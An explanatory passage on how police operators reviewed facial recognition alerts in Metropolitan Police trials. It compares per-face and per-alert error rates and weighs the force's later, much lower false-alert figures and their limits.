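The operators rejected 38% of the software's alerts, and their review probably improved the results. Eight alerts were confirmed as correct, which is 19% of all 42 alerts but 36% of the 22 that led to a completed stop. But the operators still let through at least 14 wrong matches, and most of the people whom officers stopped were not the people on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone. In the field, a person may walk out of sight before officers decide, a pressure that is absent from laboratory tasks in which volunteers compare faces at a desk.

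The counts don't show how many of the 16 rejections were correct, because nobody checked the identity of the people who were allowed to walk on, and some of them may have been wanted. Like many intelligence analysts, a police operator who rejects a match usually doesn't find out whether the decision was right.

The Metropolitan Police said it was "extremely disappointed" with the report's tone, which it called negative and unbalanced. The force put the error rate at about one in 1,000. It was dividing false alerts by all the faces scanned, while the researchers had divided correct matches by alerts. The two measures are compatible. If the cameras scan 34,000 people and raise 42 alerts, of which 34 are wrong, the error rate is one in 1,000 faces and 81% of alerts. The first figure tells a passer-by the chance of a false match, while the second helps an officer decide whether to believe an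 alert.

The force's later figures are far better by either measure. For the year to September 2025, it reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces, or about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. Even if the only correct alerts were those that led to an arrest, about 99% of alerts would have been correct. The force had changed its software and settings since the trials, so the improvement is weak evidence that operators had become better at their part of the job.

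These are also the force's own counts, whereas independent observers collected the earlier ones. The force's counts leave out wanted people who passed the cameras without an alert. The force also did not compare similar deployments with and without cameras, so its arrest figures don't show how many arrests the same officers would have made without them.

An officer who now receives a hundred alerts may see only one mistake, or none. Trusting the software is reasonable at that rate, but the officer gets very little practice at noticing its mistakes. A force could measure how well its officers notice them by mixing a few known false matches into training exercises and counting how many the officers reject.
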